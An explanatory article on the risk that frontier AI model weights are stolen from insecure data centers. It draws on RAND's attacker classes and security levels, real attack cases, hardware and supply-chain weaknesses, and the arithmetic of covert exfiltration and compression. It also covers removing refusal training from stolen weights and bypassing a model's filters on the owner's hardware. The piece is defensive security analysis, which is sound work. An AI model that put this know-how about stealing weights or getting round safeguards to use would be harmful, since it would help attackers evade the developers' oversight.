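# The risk of catastrophe from AI systems stolen through insecure data centers

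## What is the argument, step by step?

A large AI model is a set of computer files. The companies that build the most capable models keep these files secret and run them in AI data centers, which are buildings full of specialised chips for training and operating models. The worry is that someone could break into a data center, or into the computer systems attached to it, and steal a dangerous model, which the thief or a later holder would then use to do harm on a very large scale. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, published a long study of the theft alone. Its researchers described the files as the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work and wrote that a thief would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them.

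The argument from poor data center security to a mass-casualty event has several steps, and anyone who doubts even one of them has reason to doubt the conclusion.

### What there is to steal

The files contain the model's weights. Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of a connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, developers feed the network an immense quantity of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. All of the finished model's abilities, such as debugging code or explaining a chemical reaction, come from the final values of its weights rather than from instructions written by a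 programmer.

Arriving at those values is expensive. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet the finished weights can fit on a portable hard drive, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. RAND reported that frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable of their time) had reached terabytes in size by 2024. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer's service runs as before and the developer may not know about the theft.

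RAND's researchers focused on weights rather than training data or source code because the weights combine everything that makes a frontier model hard to build. Reproducing them takes data, computing power and algorithmic improvements. A thief who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) and enough computing power for inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. Many employees know the architecture, and the thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, or under five dollars for 750,000 words. The estimate is two years old and doesn't cover how the thief would get suitable chips, but even if it is much too low, generating that much text would cost far less than the hundreds of millions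 of dollars needed to build a frontier model.

Encryption can protect a model in storage if the key is kept safe, but on ordinary hardware it can't protect a model in use. To answer a question, the chips turn it into numbers and multiply those by the weights of one layer after another, repeating this for each fragment of the answer. They can't do this arithmetic with encrypted weights, so the weights have to sit unencrypted in the chips' memory. A model of several terabytes exceeds the memory of any AI chip in common use, so operators spread it over a group of chips, and they run many such groups in parallel to serve their customers. Commercial use also normally requires the model to be reachable online at all hours, which, as RAND points out, limits how far its owner can isolate it.

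OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists encryption "at rest and in transit" for unreleased weights, meaning on disk and on the network. The list, which OpenAI calls non-exhaustive, doesn't mention encrypting weights while they are in use. Confidential computing is a partial remedy. It uses hardware that keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a sealed zone of the chip. In announcing its study, RAND (2024) included it among several protections that were not yet widely used and that AI companies could have in place within a year.

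This argument applies only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access to the running model. There is no benefit in guarding a copy of an open-weight model, because anyone may download its weights.

### What the developer controls while it holds the model

Customers of a closed-weight model have no access to its weights. They use what Bengio and colleagues call an AI system, which combines one or more models with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and content filters. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. The distinction matters for theft because many of the safeguards, the measures a developer uses to limit misuse, are part of the system rather than the model.

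OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most dangerous capabilities, gives a fairly full list of safeguards, meant as examples rather than a checklist. Some change the model itself. OpenAI can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter hazardous material out of the training data, or try to erase specific knowledge afterwards. Others monitor use. Auxiliary models scan requests and answers for harmful tasks, software blocks what it can, human reviewers handle doubtful cases, and the company may ban the account or contact law enforcement. OpenAI can also limit access by checking identities, capping request rates, and reserving stronger capabilities for trusted customers.

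Further layers of protection apply before customers use a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research and close monitoring of the model's behavior once staff begin to use it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute.

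A thief who copies a model's weights gets only the safeguards trained into them, mainly the tendency to refuse harmful requests, which he can try to remove with further training. Scanning, blocking, bans and identity checks run on the developer's machines, so they don't apply to the stolen copy.

### What a breach can yield

An intruder in an AI data center could exfiltrate a model's weights, meaning copy them out of the victim's systems, and then run the model wherever he has the chips. Or he could use the model without permission on the owner's hardware, bypassing its filters. He then wouldn't need to move terabytes of data or find chips, and he might reach a version that refuses almost nothing, since OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities on variants that rarely refuse. But he would lose access once the owner noticed and shut him out. Sabotage, in which the intruder damages the model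 or plants hidden behavior in it, is a separate danger.

A customer who uses an ordinary account to get forbidden answers from a model has not breached a facility, and RAND also distinguishes this kind of misuse from theft.

California's legislators drew similar lines in SB 53, a law on frontier AI that they passed in 2025. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, the definition of a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of model weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a developer that discovers its best model has been stolen has no critical safety incident to report if nobody has yet been hurt.

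### How bad is "catastrophic"?

California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for catastrophe. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In AGORA's copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A committee analysis for the California Assembly gives the same figures. Because the definition includes storage, it can apply to a badly guarded model even if no customer has ever used it.

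The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A hacker who personally steers a stolen model through an attack on a power grid would seem to fall outside this list, no matter how many people died. So the numbers are useful for an argument about theft, but the list is too narrow.

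OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The December 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, called risks on that dollar scale "catastrophic". OpenAI's governance framework uses California's figures instead and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The company therefore uses two thresholds whose dollar amounts differ by a factor of at least a couple of hundred. The higher one may change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way.

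An attack that killed 80 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall well short of severe harm under OpenAI's. Anyone who claims that the theft of a model could be catastrophic should say which threshold they mean, since evidence that is sufficient for the lower one may be far from sufficient for the higher one.

### The six premises

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

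1. The model could cause a catastrophe if someone used it without limits.
2. Actors with the means to steal it want to have it.
3. They can breach the facility and take the model, or take over its use.
4. Once taken, the model runs without its developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.
5. Someone who comes to hold it would use it destructively or recklessly.
6. The harm would not have come anyway by other means.

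All six steps have to hold for the same model at the same time. It isn't enough for one company to have a dangerous model and another to have an insecure data center, or for a model to have been easy to steal only before it became worth stealing.

If no model is dangerous enough, a theft is a commercial loss, possibly a very large one, and perhaps a strategic setback for the country where it happened. OpenAI's capability thresholds give some idea of what "dangerous enough" would involve. In biology and chemistry, the company rates a model High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, which OpenAI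 wrote "could lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors". In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed one of its own models at that level for the first time. Such a rating is a developer's judgement about an ability, and the first premise also depends on whether a catastrophe would follow from that ability.

The argument requires that the same people both want to steal the model and be able to get past the facility's security. Bad security does no harm if nobody capable wants the model. If capable people want it but the facility keeps them out, the remaining danger comes from the model's lawful operation, which the safeguards are meant to contain. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from lone amateurs to leading states, and amateurs who want the model are no threat to a facility that only a state could break into.

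The fourth premise explains why theft is worse than ordinary misuse. If the developer could disable a stolen copy remotely, or if nobody could remove the safeguards from the weights, the thief would have roughly what a paying customer has. The premise holds only in part for an intruder who uses the model on the owner's hardware, because he has bypassed the safeguards but the owner can still cut him off. In that case, the argument covers only harms he can complete before he is discovered, or can carry out later with the answers he already has.

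It could also turn out that every holder is careful. An intelligence service that steals a model to study its engineering, or to defend its own networks, harms a rival but kills no one. The fifth premise therefore covers anyone who comes to hold the model, since the first thief may sell it, publish it, or lose it to a second thief with worse intentions. Even so, this premise is in tension with the two about motive and access. The organisations best able to rob a well-guarded data center are powerful states, which have a great deal to lose from a pandemic or a global cyberattack, while most of the people who would welcome either lack the means to get in. So the argument holds only if a capable thief is also hostile or reckless enough to cause a catastrophe, or if the model can pass from a capable thief to someone who is.

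The argument also depends on what would have happened without the theft. If the same attackers could have done the same damage with an open-weight model, a model they built themselves, or textbooks and enough time, the theft contributed nothing, and better data center security would not have prevented the damage. Both published definitions include a test of this kind. California's excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general type. OpenAI tracks only harms that are "net new", meaning that nobody could cause them at that scale or that cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.

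Both tests compare the model with a world that has no such models, which makes them too easy to pass for a claim about theft. That claim should compare the stolen model with everything else the thief could get at the time, including other developers' models. OpenAI comes closer to this in another part of its framework, where it reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Under this stricter comparison, the sixth premise can be true of a model one year and false of it the next. If a free model of equal ability appears twelve months after the theft, the thief has gained a twelve-month head start, and the argument has to show that a catastrophe could happen in that time.

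## Who would try to take a frontier model, and with what means?

Governments, rival companies, criminals, terrorists and the developer's own staff could all have a reason to want a frontier model. Their means range from one amateur with a few free days to a thousand specialists with a billion dollars.

### What a thief would want it for

Governments have the most reasons to steal a frontier model. A stolen model would save a country's companies the cost of building one, and it would give its armed forces and spies a tool for breaking into networks or sifting intelligence. It would also show the government how far ahead its rival is. A foreign government also has strong reason to want a copy if it believes the leading AI companies, which say their technology could reshape whole economies and dominate future warfare, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing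 spies*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026.

The government that tries to steal a model could be the company's own. RAND mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret, but it warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations.

Rival companies mostly want to know how a competitor builds its models. Engineers move often between AI developers, and Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who left for OpenAI. These disputes concern documents and know-how. Running a competitor's stolen weights in a commercial product would be much riskier, since any employee who knew about it could expose the company.

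Criminals could sell a model, demand money not to publish it, or use it for fraud and hacking. A terrorist group might want it for help with a weapon, which is what people usually have in mind when they talk about catastrophe.

Insiders are people whose jobs at the developer, its cloud provider or a contractor give them access to the systems. Some act for themselves. Prosecutors believe that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began taking AI secrets in 2021, shortly after a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, according to Axios' *U.S. AI companies face daunting espionage risks* (2024). Others act for a government. Axios lists spies who pose as employees and employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. Governments can also pay insiders. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, gave Saudi Arabia private information about users linked to critics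 of the kingdom, and prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars for it.

North Korean operatives use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, according to a June 2026 report by the security firm CrowdStrike, summarised in Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială, noul front al spionajului*. Most of their salaries go to the regime, and their access makes it easier to collect information.

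### How RAND sorted the attackers

RAND classified attackers by their means because motive is a poor predictor of whether a theft would succeed. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments, and six worked in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

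The researchers then compiled 38 methods that a thief could use to get at the weights. They kept a method if they found a real attack in which it had worked on some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened out of public view. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, revised the estimates over several rounds, and argued about them at in-person workshops. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published ratings are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion.

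RAND discarded estimates that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't do something it had already done. This check mostly catches underestimates, because public records can show that an attack has happened but can hardly show that a secret service is incapable of one. The experts also agreed much more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two strongest, so the study is least certain about the attackers who matter most here.

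The table lists the five classes, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and the security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to stop each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study about the theft of know-how, uses the same five classes and reprints their definitions.

| Class of operation | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Matching security level |
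|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely stop most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
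| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, access | SL3: can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
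| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

The OC classes describe operations rather than organisations. A capable hacker group that attacks many targets at random counts as OC2, but would count as OC3 if it spent months on one company. An intelligence service can run OC4 operations all year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. So the danger to a data center from China, for example, depends both on what Chinese hackers can do and on how high a priority the data center is for Beijing.

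Each security level adds measures to all those of the levels below it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. The last row is deliberately worded more weakly than the others. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from the national security community.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, OC3, because it judged that defending against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A system built to SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND names as one of the biggest risks at that level. OC3 covers only an insider's own attempt. An engineer who hands files to a foreign intelligence service is part of that service's operation, which may be OC4 or OC5, and gives it the inside access that an outside team lacks.

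### Why the gap between criminals and leading states matters most

From OC3 to OC5, the team grows a hundredfold and the budget a thousandfold. But the resources a team already has matter more than its budget, as the step from OC3 to OC4 shows. Both teams have $100,000 per person (ten people with $1 million at OC3, a hundred with $10 million at OC4), and the OC4 team's money has to last a year rather than a few months. The state team at OC4 does better because it starts with tools, access and legal powers that somebody else has already paid for.

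This is why the common practice of judging security by the cost of an attack can mislead. RAND gives the example of a Chrome browser flaw that lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine and might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A company could conclude that nobody will attack unless the prize is worth more than that. A criminal gang might have to spend the $500,000, but a leading intelligence service keeps a stock of such flaws and reuses them, so one more use costs it far less. Its main risk is that the victim notices and the software maker repairs the flaw, which would spoil it for other operations. A service would probably accept that risk for a target near the top of its list.

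A company can be very well protected against crime and still be vulnerable to a state, because many good defences work only against less capable attackers. Installing software updates promptly, for example, stops attackers who rely on published flaws, and those account for a lot of crime, but it does nothing against a flaw the software maker hasn't heard of. Of the 38 methods of attack RAND listed, eight are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Each method can be a separate path to the weights, so strength against one doesn't make up for weakness against another.

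Leading states also have the capacity to try. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. At 100 people per operation, that would occupy at least 10,000 people. RAND notes that FBI director Christopher Wray implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea, a far poorer country, allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million on its cyber forces.

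Experts disagree about how much protection would be enough against such an opponent. Some of those RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, a well-run company can protect its weights by itself, but if the second is right, a leading state can steal any model it wants badly enough.

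Recent events give some support to the pessimists. Digi24's *Cum ar fi folosit hackeri asociați cu China inteligența artificială* summarizes a New York Times report in which American officials claim that hackers linked to China broke into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, with help from an AI-based hacking tool called Artex. China's embassy in Washington responded that Beijing consistently opposes hacking, and accused others of using cybersecurity to smear China. If the officials are right, such groups can already break into networks used by agencies with long experience of espionage.

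### Signs of state interest in 2025 and 2026

AI companies behave as if they were targets. Mint reports that OpenAI has told staff in training that competitors or state-sponsored actors may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. OpenAI also asks staff to wipe whiteboards after use in case cleaning or kitchen staff are compromised. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. These warnings are evidence of what the companies fear, and some of the stories told in training are scenarios rather than recorded cases.

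Google has reported that suspected spies have approached its AI staff. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema*, an Italian summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a woman who started talking to an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York and turned up near his hotel the next day. Google's security team later told him she was very probably a spy. A member of that team said suspected cases like this had nearly doubled in a year, and many involved AI staff. Part of the rise may be because employees have learned to report such meetings.

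Other figures support this but cover much more than AI. According to Mediafax, CrowdStrike found that both state-linked hackers and criminals targeted the technology sector more than any other between April 2025 and March 2026, and that AI developers were among the high-value targets for espionage. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and China's embassy rejected its assessment. The US agency that oversees security at companies and universities with security clearances counted about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology from them in fiscal year 2025, about 7 percent more than the year before.

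The most prominent case is also the hardest to interpret. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Key4biz reports that investigators allegedly found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, told CNBC that the incident "shows the lengths that people will go to" in trying to overtake the United States. Prosecutors, however, charged Alfozan under a law on recordings, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and said they had no evidence that he worked for a government. He has pleaded not guilty.

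Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, has said he is 90 percent certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI companies, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. He may well be right, given how many people these companies have hired and how quickly, but this is his opinion and it goes further than the evidence.

There is good reason to think that several governments want secrets from AI companies, but much less evidence that any of them has made model weights one of its few top priorities, as an OC5 operation would require. Recordings of meetings and talkative engineers are useful to a state that wants weights, but just as useful to one that only wants to know a competitor's plans. The lack of a public case doesn't settle the question, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks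 they knew of had never become public.

### Would a state bother with the weights?

A sceptic could still doubt that a state would attack a data center, because there are easier ways to get much of what it wants. It can hire people who have worked at the leading companies, read what those companies publish, train its own model on their models' answers, or simply ask people for information. Trud's *Сексуален шпионаж* relates an October 2025 report in The Times of London that China and Russia were using investors, business people and academics instead of trained agents to approach Americans in technology. China was also said to run start-up competitions in the United States to obtain business plans.

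Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a reason to prefer this approach. They concluded that some algorithmic insights, the know-how for building better models, may be worth more than the weights of any one model, because a country can apply them to every model it builds afterwards. They are also far easier to steal. A thief has to get a terabyte-sized file of weights out of the building, but the idea behind a major advance may be simple enough to pick up from an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts they consulted rated approaches through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

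This reply is strongest for China, which has engineers and chips of its own. Know-how is of little use to a country that can't train a large model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge, while a thief can use stolen weights at once. A poorer state, or one that wants a particular hacking ability this year, would therefore still have a reason to steal the weights. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the know-how that went into them. And stealing know-how can lead to stealing weights, since an intelligence service that has recruited an engineer to talk about his work may later ask him to copy something.

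### Those who can and those who would

The operations most likely to defeat strong security belong to a few governments, which want a model for advantage over their rivals. The terrorist groups, apocalyptic sects and lone fanatics that most people picture when they worry about AI and mass murder are far less capable. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, with at most the equivalent of ten professionals and $1 million. A lone fanatic with some computer skills would be OC1 or OC2 unless he worked at the developer.

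AI itself may narrow the gap between small groups and states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, writes that he expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. RAND defined its classes of attackers in 2024 by number of people and budget, and if software can do the work of skilled hackers, ten people with $1 million can attempt more than they could then. But software won't give them legal cover, a tap on the telephone network or an agent who joined the company years ago, which are still available only to states.

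## By which routes could a model leave a data center?

To steal a model, a thief has to get into the building or onto its network, gain access to the weights, and move a copy to machines they control. An outside hacker has to do all three, while an engineer who works with the weights already has access and only has to do the last.

A model is harder to get out of a data center than most stolen data. A list of passwords or customers is small enough to be hidden in ordinary network traffic, but a frontier model takes up terabytes. Much of the debate about securing weights is therefore about how to make transferring them out slow and easy to notice.

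### Nine kinds of attack

RAND sorted its 38 methods of attack into nine groups. The table gives one real case for each group, mostly from outside AI, where many more cases are public.

| Kind of attack | Methods | What it involves | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Making a machine carry out the attacker's commands, usually through a flaw in its software | WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries |
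| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Stealing or guessing passwords and keys, or tricking people into giving them up | A hacker got into Uber's systems in 2022 with deceptive messages tailored to their target |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the mechanism that decides who may enter, rather than stealing one person's key | Intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, forged certificates in 2011 and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
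| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a way to the data that the security team has overlooked | An employee of Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB stick with confidential security plans in the street |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting flaws in AI software and chips, or reconstructing a model from its answers | A flaw that came to light in January 2024 let one program read another's data in the memory of a graphics chip |
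| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, reading the signals that equipment gives off, or reaching networks that have no internet connection | The CIA picked up signals from an Egyptian cipher machine with microphones in an office below the embassy |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Reaching the machines in person, by trickery, burglary or force | Thieves posing as night cleaners installed devices that record keystrokes at a Japanese bank's London office |
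| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with a product or service that the victim relies on | Hackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds reached Microsoft, Intel and many US government departments |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, blackmailing, deceiving or planting staff | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade |

These cases show only that each method has worked against someone. The experts who rated the methods for RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. They also counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if reaching them would take several more attacks. So a high rating doesn't mean that the method alone would be enough to steal a model from a well-guarded data center.

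Serious operations combine several methods. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used at least four zero-days, flaws that a software maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. According to press reports that RAND cites, the people behind Stuxnet also attacked five suppliers beforehand and set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz with a USB stick. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, which made the operation harder but didn't prevent it.

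Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, and an outsider typically takes about five years to find one that somebody else has already discovered. Several barriers, along with software that watches for intruders, can hold off an attacker who has two zero-days, but one who has fifty may be able to defeat each barrier and the monitoring software as well. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the software's maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know about most zero-days reported from China before anyone has fixed them.

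Attacks through people are easier than they may sound, because a recruiter can trick an employee who wouldn't knowingly help a spy. As RAND points out, the recruiter can pretend to be anyone and fit his story to what the employee already believes. For example, he might tell an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast that he has a plan for slowing it down. The engineer might hand over a file without knowing that it was going to a foreign intelligence service, and would have no reason to report the contact as attempted espionage.

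Two of the AI-specific methods need no break-in. An outsider can ask a model a great many questions and use the answers to train an imitation of it, which is called distillation, or to try to calculate the weights themselves. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models. Some experts who spoke to RAND thought it would be very easy to steal a useful model this way, while others thought it obviously infeasible.

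### What is different about AI data centers

An ordinary data center is mostly a warehouse of separate servers for customers its operator knows. An AI data center has to work as a single machine, with many thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, and it may serve customers who have nothing to do with one another. This comparison comes from SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, a press report on a list of ten risks that Lava Labs published in 2026 under the name FORGE. From most to least severe, they are:

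1. tampering with firmware or hardware
2. weaknesses in the networks that connect the chips
3. poor separation between customers who use the same machines
4. insecure management networks
5. compromised suppliers
6. insecure building systems, such as cooling and power
7. careless handling of data and model files
8. gaps in certification and in what providers disclose
9. insecure services for running the facility's machines
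10. slow repair of known flaws

The ranking is one organisation's judgement, and it covers sabotage and disruption as well as theft. For weight theft alone, careless handling of model files should probably rank higher than seventh.

The top five all involve layers below the operating system. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a machine and controls its parts. Most security software runs on top of the operating system, so it may not detect an intruder who has changed the firmware, and reinstalling the operating system may not remove the intruder. SecurityWeek reports that attacks at this level are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster of machines.

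Management networks are one possible route. Most servers contain a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets staff monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. An operator with many thousands of servers could hardly manage without them. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, warns that an intruder who takes over these controllers gains lasting access to every system they control, often in ways that are difficult or impossible to detect. The warning deserves some weight because NVIDIA uses such controllers in its own systems and has little to gain from exaggerating the danger.

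*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, describes three ways weights could leave over a connection: the main network, the management network, and covert channels that nobody designed to carry data. An operator who watches only the main network could miss a theft through either of the others.

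Shared hardware is another possible route. AI developers run many of their models on rented machines in other companies' data centers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that these developers control their own software but not the wiring between the chips, the neighbouring machines or the building. A finished model is also more exposed than one in training. Developers usually train a model in a few tightly managed clusters, where its weights keep changing, but once it is in service the same weights stay in chip memory at many sites for long periods. Another customer on the same equipment, or someone with physical access to it, may be able to read the weights without breaking into the developer's software.

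Confidential computing, which seals off part of the hardware, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. According to Jain and colleagues, it controls which programs may read a chip's main memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, and if one machine in a group lacks the feature, the whole group loses the protection. They have a reason to stress this gap, because they are proposing their own defence for it. But RAND, which strongly favours confidential computing, also wrote in 2024 that the versions then available for AI chips gave no protection against physical attacks.

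A data center's security depends on the many companies that supply it. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation, and it considers parts made in China especially risky. Hackers got into the American retailer Target through the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning, and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. AI software has the same weakness, and RAND thought popular platforms for building and running models would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so many outside components.

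A working chip's power use, heat, sound and radio waves can all reveal something about what it is calculating. Reading secrets from these signals is called a side-channel attack. Many experts think the signals carry far too little information for anyone to collect a whole model this way. But a decryption key is tiny by comparison, and a thief who has the key may not need anything else from the signals. RAND cites researchers who extracted keys from ordinary computers from outside the room, with $3,000 of equipment. IAPS believes that today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, but nobody outside the chip companies can easily check because the designs are secret.

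The risk of theft also depends on where a data center is. Limited energy and slow permitting are pushing construction abroad, and IAPS expects many new data centers to be built outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. A host government, or whoever overthrows it, can send people to enter the facilities. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. An open seizure would warn the developer, and RAND expects that taking a facility by military force would provoke serious retaliation, whereas a secret arrangement with local staff would do neither.

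Chip makers, builders, cloud companies and AI developers share responsibility for these weak points, so each can assume that another has dealt with them. Common rules would help, but IAPS found that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines the general standards that operators use instead, and looks for assumptions about a facility's design and what its operator can see that do not hold for AI.

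### How long it takes to send a model

The large size of model weights is the defenders' main natural advantage, and the reason IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible". The time a transfer takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the thief can first compress the file to a tenth of its size, the transfer time also falls to a tenth.

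| Speed of transfer | Full 2-terabyte model | After tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |

Many homes now have a gigabit connection, and a large data center has far more capacity than that. A thief who didn't care about being noticed could therefore send out a model in an afternoon, if nobody stopped him. To stay hidden, he would have to send it slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic, which would give the defenders more time to catch him.

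Suppose defenders have a 1 percent chance of noticing the transfer on any given day. A thief who needs 185 days has about a 16 percent chance of finishing undetected. If he needs only 18.5 days, his chance rises to 83 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented, and the real one would depend on the facility and the thief's behavior. But with these numbers, faster transfer or greater compression makes a theft that would probably be caught likely to succeed.

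A capable intruder could stay hidden for half a year. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have remained in critical American networks for months or even years before anyone found them. But an intruder who steadily sends out data gives defenders more to notice than one who mostly stays inactive.

Compressing a model's weights may help thieves more than defenders have assumed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated that an attacker could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, which would cut the time for a covert transfer from months to days. They ran their main tests on models far smaller than frontier models, so the upper end of that range is partly a projection.

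### Limits on outgoing traffic

A language model's normal output is tiny compared with its weights. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a 2-terabyte model is as large as about 670 million pages. An operator can therefore limit how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit lets answers through but makes stealing the whole file extremely slow.

For its security level 4, which should stop most operations by leading states, RAND suggested capping all outgoing traffic, for example at 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 2-terabyte model, that would be 100 gigabytes a year, so a thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy the whole model. RAND also wanted the limit built into the hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more, because a remote intruder who takes control of the software can switch off a limit that exists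 only in software.

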